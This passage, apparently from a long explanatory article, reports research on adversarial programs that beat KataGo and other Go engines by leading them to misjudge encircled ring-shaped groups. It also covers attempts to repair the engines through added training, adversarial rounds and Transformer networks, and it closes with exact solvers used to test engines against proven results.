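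The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a human novice beats the adversary. Rating systems such as Elo assume that results mostly follow a single order of strength. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had argued such loops should become rarer as Go players get stronger. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

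The adversary had a slight disadvantage in the test against humans because its search still used KataGo's policy network to predict its opponent's moves, and so predicted replies that a beginner would not make. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed much, because the adversary also does poorly against versions of KataGo that it was not trained to beat.

### One game in detail

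Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and a co-author, analysed a typical win for the adversary. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the restriction on passing.

White's opening moves were poor, and KataGo's win estimate was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 White began building a compact group in an area where Black was strong. By normal standards this group was dead, and Black enclosed it. Elsewhere White played mostly near the edges and left Black the centre. Pelrine suspected that leaving Black the centre helped White later, because KataGo tends to leave moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

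At move 74, White began using the apparently dead stones to encircle the black stones around them. The encirclement took more than 100 moves, during which Black's stones in the upper left became cut off from the rest and formed a nearly closed loop.

KataGo had its last chance to save the group at move 189. Several straightforward moves would have saved it, and Black would still have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo chose a different move, and the group could no longer escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to recover.

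At move 189 the ring apparently still lacked one stone. KataGo misjudged it anyway, so its network may treat a nearly closed ring like a closed one.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. This was partly because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search, so it predicted that KataGo would overlook the danger. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game. A win for KataGo is therefore weak evidence that it had judged the ring correctly.

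### Humans and other programs

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then beat several programs without computer assistance. The method has three steps, and the player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game:

1. Build a small group where the program will surround it, and leave the program good reasons to close the ring.
2. Surround the ring loosely from outside, keeping plenty of liberties on the surrounding groups.
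3. Make the capture unavoidable before the program defends.

In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, and by move 122 White had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project and at the time the strongest program available on KGS. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then gave the same program three, five and finally nine *handicap stones*, free stones placed on the board before the first move, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps, and the program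 could easily have lived or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

The method does not require Pelrine's level of skill. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a member called gennan reported that a much weaker amateur, ranked 5 kyu, had already described a successful attempt on another Go server.

Other programs have the same weakness. *Transfer*, another page on the project's website, reports that the adversary, without further training, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The page shows two of the wins over Leela Zero, and in both the adversary finished owning every point on the board. In the six losses shown, it was 21.5 to 52.5 points behind.

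These low win rates are poor evidence of how well Leela Zero and ELF judge rings, because the adversary had learned to lead KataGo into building one and its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. A program with different preferences may avoid the shape by accident. When Wu entered positions with rings directly into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, all three misjudged them badly. Pelrine, who could adapt to the opponent, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Others have used the method to beat ELF, a program called Sai, and FineArt, a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent.

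Wu had done these tests in about 2020 or 2021, before the adversary existed, so at least one person already knew that programs misjudged rings. Wang and colleagues learned of this only after they had rediscovered the weakness by training the adversary. Before then, nobody had shown that a player could use the weakness to win consistently.

### Near-certainty until the capture

Wang and colleagues tracked both programs' win estimates through the adversary's games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then switched to predicting a loss, often one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate after Lee's wedge was only about 70% before it fell. The researchers describe their figures as value network estimates, but they label some of the averages as KataGo's at 4,096 visits, so those may include search.

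They also measured the error with a quantity called *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single prediction is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the program gave to the eventual winner. An even guess (p = 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. If KataGo gives itself 99% and loses, p is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss stayed well above its usual level in self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end. This fits with a reversal just before the capture, since a game can continue long after the ring is gone.

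In some games, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth before settling. In one randomly chosen game, it changed abruptly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

The adversary's six-block network judged these games better than KataGo's 40-block network. The adversary had trained on huge numbers of such positions, which suggests that the rarity of rings in KataGo's training is part of the problem. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the adversary learned to predict results against KataGo in particular. It could rate a position as winning even if the position was lost against correct play, because KataGo usually failed to defend.

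### How far ahead is the capture?

The adversary can take more than 100 moves to surround a ring, but for most of that time KataGo can still save the group in a few moves. The foresight KataGo needs should therefore be measured by the number of moves from its last chance to save the ring until the capture, not by the length of the whole encirclement.

Pelrine measured this in two sets of 25 games that KataGo lost. The count follows the fastest capture but includes any delaying moves KataGo played. The mean was 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) for an earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.36 moves (standard deviation 2.69) for the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. The adversary probably learned to set longer traps more often because it had trained against a KataGo that searched more,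 though KataGo may also have escaped more of the short ones.

These are short distances for a Go program. With two plausible moves at each turn, a search of 1,600 visits covers about ten moves ahead, and a search of ten million covers about 23. The search could therefore usually have reached the capture if it had explored the right moves.

To find out how much search KataGo needed, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits. Each was KataGo's last chance to win, and Pelrine had chosen positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves. Moves that only postponed the decision, such as a threat that White had to answer, counted as inconclusive. The researchers ran the same test on the six positions, from the first set of 25 games, in which the capture was only three moves away, as in the diagram at the start of this section.

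| Visits | Ten positions: right move | Inconclusive | Wrong move | Six three-move traps: right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the last of the three-move traps, KataGo still chose the wrong move at a million visits and found the right one at 2.5 million. The number of moves it had to look ahead cannot be the main reason, because even with ten plausible moves at every turn, there would be only 1,000 three-move sequences. The search must have spent nearly all its visits on other lines. If the value network rates the ring as safe, moves that ignore the danger look good, and the search rarely examines the few replies that would show the ring is in danger.

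KataGo also failed in some positions with far more search than this. The researchers took five positions from random games that it had lost at a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find the winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly 100 times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The researchers do not report how many moves away the capture was in these positions, so the traps may have been longer than the ones in the table.

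Distance still matters, because it determines how easily the search can correct the network's error. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by surrounding large groups that had few liberties, often without a ring. KataGo could usually save these groups until the move before the capture, and the attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on rings, but many of its captures still took too few moves to beat KataGo with search. It began to win consistently against 4,096 visits only towards the end of its 545 million steps, when its traps took more moves.

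An attacker can deliberately widen the gap between the deciding move and the loss. In one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, while it still had several liberties, and the capture came about 40 moves later. Tseng and colleagues write that the deciding move can come almost any number of moves before the loss. They contrast this with a different attack on KataGo, which has a short, fixed gap and works poorly against a program that searches more.

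The network also seems to learn more slowly about positions further from the capture. In early 2023, after KataGo's training had begun to include rings, Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over the following months.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that is probably difficult because of the number of moves involved. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them all, which encloses a large white group. The method is easy to state. If White plays between two columns, Black joins those two at once, and otherwise Black joins any pair. But Black must keep this up for many moves, and one wrong reply loses. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position looks nothing like a normal game,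 so its rarity may also have contributed to the losses.

### Breaking the ring with one stone

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on pairs of almost identical positions, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. If KataGo misjudged rings only because they are large groups in complicated fights, opening the ring should make little difference.

One pair of boards came from a game between a human and KataGo. The researchers changed the colour of a single stone, which opened the ring without changing the groups' liberties, their life or death, or the best next moves. The score changed by at most one point, not enough to affect who was winning. A second pair, built by hand, differed in two neighbouring stones and had the same score on both boards. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently. Since the capture was the same number of moves away on both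 boards, this is strong evidence that the error depends on the ring itself.

Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test on an 11×11 board, using a program they had trained themselves with a Transformer network in place of KataGo's layers of small filters. Black was winning, but with the ring closed, the program gave White an average win estimate of 79.9% after 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to open the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With the ring closed and 2,048 visits, it was 6.5%, so a modest amount of extra search corrected the error in this position.

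Wang and colleagues also looked for the part of KataGo's network that responds to a closed ring. They compared the network's internal values on the two boards of each pair, sampling one layer per block. Most differences were small until layer 26, nearly two-thirds of the way through the network, where two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly over the whole board. The same channels stood out in both pairs described above and, more faintly, in a third pair, made by moving one stone by one point in a position where the ring was safe. When the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, those channels showed nothing unusual.

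They then compared two versions of KataGo on the same position, one from before its training included rings and one from after. The same channels differed again, so the additional training had changed the network's response to a closed ring in much the same way as opening the ring did.

These comparisons show which channels respond to a ring, but not that they cause the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues did not replace the channels' values, whereas Du did so for ladders in Leela Zero. They also caution that the error may begin earlier, because the differences between versions of KataGo start to grow around layers 16 to 22. It is plausible that these channels appear late in the network, since information needs many more layers to travel around a large ring than to reach a ladder from a distant stone.

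### Counting around a ring

Wu proposed an explanation in an online discussion of the exploit. A network's small filters pass information only between neighbouring points, so the network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of four to the west, while another count would travel in the opposite direction. If the group is a line, or a tree with branches, each count stops when it reaches an end, and the totals are correct.

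A ring has no end, so the count can keep going around and add the same liberties again. In the diagram at the start of this section, one lap would give three liberties and two laps would give six, ignoring that *c* touches two of the ring's stones. A network with 40 blocks has about 80 layers, enough for five laps of that ring, so it could treat a group with three liberties as though it had fifteen.

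A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, searching a graph without recording which points have been visited, which works on trees but fails on loops. Tracking the liberties would use more of the neural network's capacity, and self-play provides little incentive to learn it. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

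The same error could affect eyes, where it would do more damage because two eyes guarantee a group's safety and many liberties do not. A network that counted one eye twice would rate a doomed group as permanently safe. This may also explain KataGo's behaviour better than a simple miscount of liberties. KataGo's inputs directly mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so such a miscount is a poor explanation for estimates above 99% shortly before a capture.

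Wu's main evidence is a set of edited positions. When he opened the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared, and it did not matter whether the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the group inside. He also looked at KataGo's predictions of who would own each point at the end of the game. The large errors appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring, but not when he made other changes that didn't affect the correct result.

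An older experiment supports the idea that information travels along a group step by step. Wu had trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the board and examined their ownership predictions for long groups. The networks predicted that stones near an eye were safe, but not more distant stones in the same group.

One participant in the online discussion doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, since those groups don't contain a large ring. In the forum thread, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the network had generalized without having taken it apart. Wu agreed that the explanation was "definitely" not proven and said that it rested partly on inspecting the network's internal values and partly on its behaviour. In the earlier discussion,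 he had said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea that the failure comes from small filters combined with scarce examples.

The edited positions show that the ring matters, but not that the network counts anything by going around it repeatedly. To explain KataGo's error at move 189 of the annotated game, when the ring was apparently one stone short of closing, the theory must also assume that the count passes between stones that are not yet connected. This may happen because the network treats stones that can easily be joined as one group.

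The Transformer program of Tseng and colleagues presents a bigger difficulty, because it misjudged rings too, even on the 11×11 board, although a Transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. They conclude that layers of small filters do not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper Transformer might not have it. Before anyone tried this, Wu had said he had no idea whether a Transformer would do better. The other half of his explanation, that self-play produces too few rings to make the correct rule worth learning, applies equally to a Transformer.

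## Attempts to repair KataGo

If KataGo misjudges rings because they are rare in its training games, adding games with rings should correct the error. David Wu began adding such games in December 2022, after the team behind the adversary had published an early version of its attack. The extra games nearly eliminated the original adversary's wins. But researchers then trained new adversaries that beat the repaired networks, usually by capturing a slightly different ring.

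### Starting self-play games from rings

KataGo already started some of its self-play games from unusual positions instead of an empty board. Tseng and colleagues put the share at 14% and give a notoriously complicated corner opening as one example. Wu added hand-written positions in which the adversary's attack on a ring was under way. These included contrasting examples with different numbers of liberties and eyes, so a network could not do well by rating every ring as dead.

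KataGo received very little training on rings compared with the week of training on problem 120. Only about 0.08% of its games, or one in 1,250, started from rings. The share was kept small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play. Wu later added ring positions that online players had discovered, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

Ordinary games provide few useful examples because rings are rare and because, as Wu explained in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, a ring that a network evaluates by the wrong method is often alive anyway. The adversary's games made it much easier to generate examples in which the error mattered.

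The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. It won none of 50 games against a 60-block KataGo network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. It had won 97% of games against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Fifty games can't rule out a true win rate of up to about 7%, but the drop is still very large.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against networks that had learned from the ring positions. This took the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor, about half as much computation as the original training. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), which is compatible with a true win rate of about 7% to 33%. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

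Tseng and colleagues went on to test later networks against adversaries. They set two goals for a repaired program. It should not lose through mistakes that a human could easily correct, and training an adversary that reliably beats it should take a lot of computation.

The KataGo network from December 2023 had received more than twice as much ring training as the one from May. The researchers trained the 2023 adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, replacing its opponent with newer KataGo networks over several months. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The stones inside the ring now had almost the same shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had removed many other ways to attack, leaving the adversary with a narrower method.

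In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, by capturing larger, oblong rings. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

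The new adversary also won 35% of games against the older network from December at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network did. The weakness to large rings therefore existed before February 2024, and the positions added that month had not removed it. A human expert used the same method to beat the December network.

### A two-stone gift

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not depend on rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network for about 1,700 GPU-days. The resulting adversary won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 the network needs to play better than any human.

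The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo adds a second stone to a single stone that the adversary can capture. The adversary takes both, and KataGo needs to capture one stone in return. But that would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone, and the *superko* rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo therefore cannot recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

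The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo gains nothing from it even without the superko rule. KataGo had also trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the superko rule did. He suggested that the network had learned from ordinary games, where similar shapes are fairly common and harmless, and had not learned the exception.

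Wu also noted that the mistake takes only two or three moves. The gift is therefore a recognition failure that involves almost no distance, and more search easily corrects it. The adversary's win rate drops sharply as KataGo's visits increase, whereas the ring attacks remain effective at tens of thousands of visits.

The gift does not seem to be a side effect of the ring training, because older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions when Wu tested them. After he added examples to the training in February 2024, the gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

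### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary itself instead of starting games from chosen positions. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the current adversary stops improving. It plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
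2. Train the adversary against the improved KataGo, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

This method doesn't require a Go expert to write positions, and it devotes a far larger share of games to the attack than Wu did. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the final defended network at 4,096 visits, although both were still far better than any human.

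Each defended network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained with. It also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because games against them were still in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays bad Go. In the first round, KataGo's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days did not eliminate the losses.

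The final adversary won 59% of games against the final defended network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary in the nine rounds used a variation of the ring. In one round the group inside the ring was very large, and in others it was small or contained one or more ko fights. The final adversary built a small diamond of stones, which KataGo enclosed in a square. Tseng and colleagues say that a human who could defend against one of these variations could almost certainly defend against the rest.

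The researchers also tested the final network against two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from the early version that did not yet capture rings. It still learned to use a ring, this time by leading KataGo to connect parts of the ring with *bamboo joints*, each made of two parallel pairs of stones with a gap of two points between them. Bamboo joints are usually strong because if the opponent plays in one of the two points, the player normally connects at the other. Here the adversary surrounded the ring and threatened to cut a joint. KataGo connected the joint when it could have captured one of the adversary's many exposed stones, and the adversary captured the entire ring on its next move.

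This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. The deciding mistake came immediately before the capture, so distance can't explain it. With more search, KataGo mostly avoided the mistake, and the adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits.

The other test adversary started from the original ring adversary and learned to pass for its first few moves. When it played Black, this worked only because a setting stopped KataGo from passing in reply and winning immediately. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, says it is unclear what the passes accomplish, since KataGo's network receives only the last five moves. They may produce an unfamiliar number of stones on the board or suit the adversary's style elsewhere. The adversary also won with rings, in 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

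The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection when it searched more, but it is hard to say how much because training an adversary is unpredictable. An attack that stops improving is weak evidence that no better one exists. The final adversary beat the networks targeted in rounds five, six and eight, even at high visit counts, although the adversaries trained in those rounds had done badly against them. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against KataGo with search.

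### A Transformer in place of small filters

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that *convolutional networks*, which are built from small filters, count a ring's liberties or eyes more than once. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a *vision transformer*, a Transformer originally designed for images. It has 16 layers and compares two-by-two squares of points instead of single points. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but trained the new network from scratch on self-play games, so it did not inherit any behaviour from KataGo.

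Training took 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits the program played at about the level of the best humans, and at 65,536 its estimated rating was above any human's. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the Transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, even though it can't beat a competent amateur by playing normally. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the Transformer program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It again captured rings, this time with small groups inside them and little open space left on the board. A human expert could also carry out this attack.

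For comparison, the researchers trained a ten-block convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the Transformer also beat this network easily, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to Transformers. Both programs became vulnerable to rings early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that the Transformer may be slightly more resistant.

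These results show that the weakness can arise without small filters. Wu could still be right about KataGo, because a Transformer could misjudge rings for a different reason. The two programs had the same kinds of input and learned from the same kind of self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely cause. Their Transformer had only about a fortieth as much training as the KataGo network the original adversary attacked. A separate copy that learned from KataGo's games became considerably stronger, so the design could learn more than self-play had taught it.

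Network design may still affect how severe the problem is. Ju and colleagues also tested their mixed network of small filters and Transformer blocks, which had done better on ladders, against the original ring adversary. It defended better than a conventional network of the same depth. Tseng and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work and describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable to rings.

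### A rule for rings or a collection of examples

After KataGo trained on one kind of ring, adversaries could beat it again by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A person who has lost to a ring once usually learns to capture the stones inside it in time. KataGo had not learned an equivalent rule, which would have protected it against most other kinds of ring.

Wu does not think the shape an adversary uses means much. A ring can be large or small, its eyes can be large, small or missing, and its stones can be firmly or loosely connected. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and each group can have any number of liberties, some dependent on a ko. Six features with three possible values each would already give 729 kinds of position. An adversary only has to find one kind that KataGo misjudges, and then it gains little by looking for others.

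Self-play explores the variety of ordinary capturing races fairly well because they are very common. According to Wu, too little of what a network learns from them carries over to rings.

In an interview with Go Magic, he gave an example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but not for rings. Players and networks need to distinguish real eyes from *false eyes*, which the attacker can eventually force the defender to fill. In the middle of the board, an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule works because the stones around a false eye belong to separate parts of the group, and the attacker can threaten to capture one part by itself. But if the group forms a ring, its two halves may meet at two such eyes. Each half has a liberty in both eyes, so the attacker can't capture either half, and the group lives. Go players call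 this shape a *two-headed dragon*. It surprises human players too, but most understand it once someone explains it.

The defended networks learned more than the exact positions they trained on. The network from the nine rounds had not trained against the adversary that used bamboo joints or the one that passed at the start, but each won at most 5% of games against it at 4,096 visits, far less than the original adversary had won against the undefended network. If KataGo had learned only to recognize particular arrangements of stones, more search should have helped it much less against these new rings. Most plausibly, training improved its evaluation of rings similar to the examples, and search could then correct many of the remaining errors. The final adversary found rings that KataGo still misjudged despite the added training and search.

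### Whether more training could be enough

The results can also support a more hopeful view of adversarial training. KataGo learned to defeat every fixed adversary it trained against, using little computation. In the fourth of the nine rounds, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. Over all nine rounds, training the adversaries used 18 times as much computation as training KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, says that attacking the defended programs took more computation than attacking the original KataGo.

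The table lists the main attacks. The column for added training excludes the training of the earlier adversary that each attack started from, and the next column includes it.

| Target | Method | Added training (GPU-days) | Total cost as share of target's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
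| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring around a diamond | 1,005 | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 1,237 | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
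| Network after nine rounds | Ring after opening passes | 211 | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Transformer program | Ring | 409 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The 467% for the Transformer program reflects how little training that program received, not an unusually expensive attack.

The compute needed for an attack doesn't rise steadily. Beating the May 2024 network took about a quarter as much added training as beating the one from May 2023, and the adversary won more often. This is partly because the 2024 attack started from an adversary that could already beat a KataGo trained on rings. But a real attacker could do the same, since published adversaries remain available after KataGo has been trained to beat them. The nine rounds raised the compute needed for the best attack to 26% of the compute used to train its target, which is still far less than training another KataGo would take.

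For most users, the amount of computation required matters less than the rarity of large rings, which seldom appear in the ordinary games people review with KataGo. Training an adversary by this method also requires access to the program's network, which is easy to get for a free program but not for a closed one. These protections are weaker against a determined opponent, because human experts have copied several of the attacks by hand.

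The defenses tried so far may also have included too little variety. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much compute to find. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks could fully protect a Go program. In the nine rounds, 18% of the games were against an adversary, but there were only nine adversaries, each descended from the last, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity. The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for attack methods that use less compute, training against a population of opponents, or letting the defended program keep learning while it is being attacked, but they did not test any of these ideas.

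### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million self-play games to KataGo's continued training since November 2020. In May 2024 the project released its first network with a larger, 28-block design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. According to KataGo's training page, a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo supplied another 28-block network in March 2026, trained mostly on KataGo's public data. In April they added a larger, 40-block network, which the project began using for self-play and now rates as its strongest.

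According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a privately trained network released in April 2025 may lack some fixes for blind spots because the main run was still training on them. The page also says that a small six-block network may be especially weak at judging very large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are in such cases".

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he said that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". Capturing races can vary in so many ways that adding examples by hand will always leave some combination that the network gets wrong, especially when the ring is large.

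In 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match, as Live in the Future reports. The win drew attention to KataGo's limits in ordinary play, though Shin had a two-stone handicap and, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), more time. He does not appear to have used a ring, so the match provides little evidence about whether KataGo's repairs have worked.

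The KataGo project also released a network design based on Transformers in 2026. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, Transformers had played worse than convolutional networks with the same amount of computation, but the new design seems to have reversed this. AI Sensei, which now uses the strongest of the new networks for its game reviews, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

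AI Sensei does not mention rings, and there appears to be no published test of how the new networks handle them. If these networks learned from KataGo's recent games, then unlike the Transformer of Tseng and colleagues, they have trained on Wu's ring positions. Testing the new networks with the old adversaries would be easy but not very informative, because KataGo has repeatedly learned to beat old adversaries and then lost to new ones. A meaningful test would require training a new adversary against them.

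## Testing engines against exact solutions

People usually look for a Go program's mistakes by consulting a stronger program, which may make the same mistakes. Leela Zero, for example, answered the wedge in AlphaGo's fourth game with the same doubtful move as AlphaGo. An exact solver avoids this problem because it proves the result against every possible defence.

Self-play shows, even without a solver, that the programs are imperfect. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that both Black and White win games. If both sides played perfectly, the same colour would win every time. But this doesn't show which moves were wrong, or how many, and experts can badly misjudge how well a program plays. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) give the example of awari, a traditional African board game. Its two top programs were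 thought to play almost perfectly until researchers solved the game and found that the programs had chosen correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

Go has been solved exactly only on boards far smaller than the standard 361 points. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards of up to 30 points, including 5×6, where Black wins by four. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and they estimate that 6×6 would take at least 50 days on a machine running 192 threads. The results also depend on the rules. On a 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the simplified ko rules of earlier solvers, but by only 12 if the rules forbid repeating any earlier position.

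On larger boards, solvers can handle only special positions. Researchers have used two kinds to test learned programs: problems about whether a single group can live, and late endgames in which the remaining fights don't affect each other.

### Proving that a group lives

To prove that White can save a group, a solver must find a good reply to every Black move. On a full-sized board, Black has hundreds of legal moves at each turn, most of them nowhere near the group. An older solver needed a person to mark the part of the board that mattered. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a solver that identifies this area automatically, using *relevance zones*. A relevance zone is a set of points that is enough to guarantee the win, however the stones outside it change.

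The diagram shows a small invented example in the corner of a full-sized board, with X for Black, O for White and Black to move.

```
3  X X X X X X .
2  O O O O O X .
1  . . . . O X .
   A B C D E F G
```

Suppose the solver first tries a Black move on the far side of the board. White replies at B1, which leaves one eye at A1 and another in the space at C1 and D1. This result depends only on the ten points from A1 to E1 and A2 to E2, so they form the relevance zone, and the same reply works against every Black move outside it. The solver now has only four Black moves left to check. White answers A1 or B1 with C1, and C1 or D1 with B1, and lives each time, so the solver examines five Black moves in total instead of almost 350.

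The solver uses a neural network and a tree search like AlphaZero's to choose which moves to try first, but the proof does not rely on their estimates. If the network is wrong, the solver only takes longer. Ordinary AlphaZero training values slow and fast wins equally, but slow wins lead to long proofs, so Shih and colleagues trained their network to save the group in as few moves as possible.

The test set was 106 full-board problems from a two-volume dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun. The older solver solved 11 of them. Relevance zones raised this to 36, and the new training raised it to 68. A later version solved 83, with five minutes for each problem. Unlike the programs that misread ladders, this version stores the stones inside each proven zone and recognizes the same pattern when it comes up in another variation.

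The solver counts a group as saved only if it has two eyes or an equivalent shape that Black could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. It does not accept survival through a ko or a standoff, so some of the 23 unsolved problems may be outside its scope rather than too hard. Researchers have also used the method to prove results on a 7×7 board, in a variant where Black must capture every White stone to win. According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), solvers have settled 16 selected three-move openings of that game.

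### Where the solver's network disagreed with the proof

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines seven of the 83 solved problems in detail. It compares the proofs with the solver's own network and does not test KataGo. The network has only five blocks and learned from 2.5 million self-play games that started from life-and-death problems, so its errors are weak evidence of how KataGo would judge the same positions. However, the errors do show what a network trained by self-play can get wrong in a position with a proven answer.

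The worst errors involved a technique called *ishi-no-shita*, "under the stones". A player lets the opponent capture some stones, then plays in the space they leave and captures some of the opponent's stones in return. One of these problems is a classic that also appears in an old Chinese collection, the *Xuanxuan Qijing*. White moves first and has to save a group in the corner by giving up stones. In one line of the solution, it goes like this:

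1. White plays the key first move. The policy network gave it a prior of 11%, the second highest on the board.
2. Black answers, and White captures with move 3.
3. Black captures in return and has taken four white stones by move 6.
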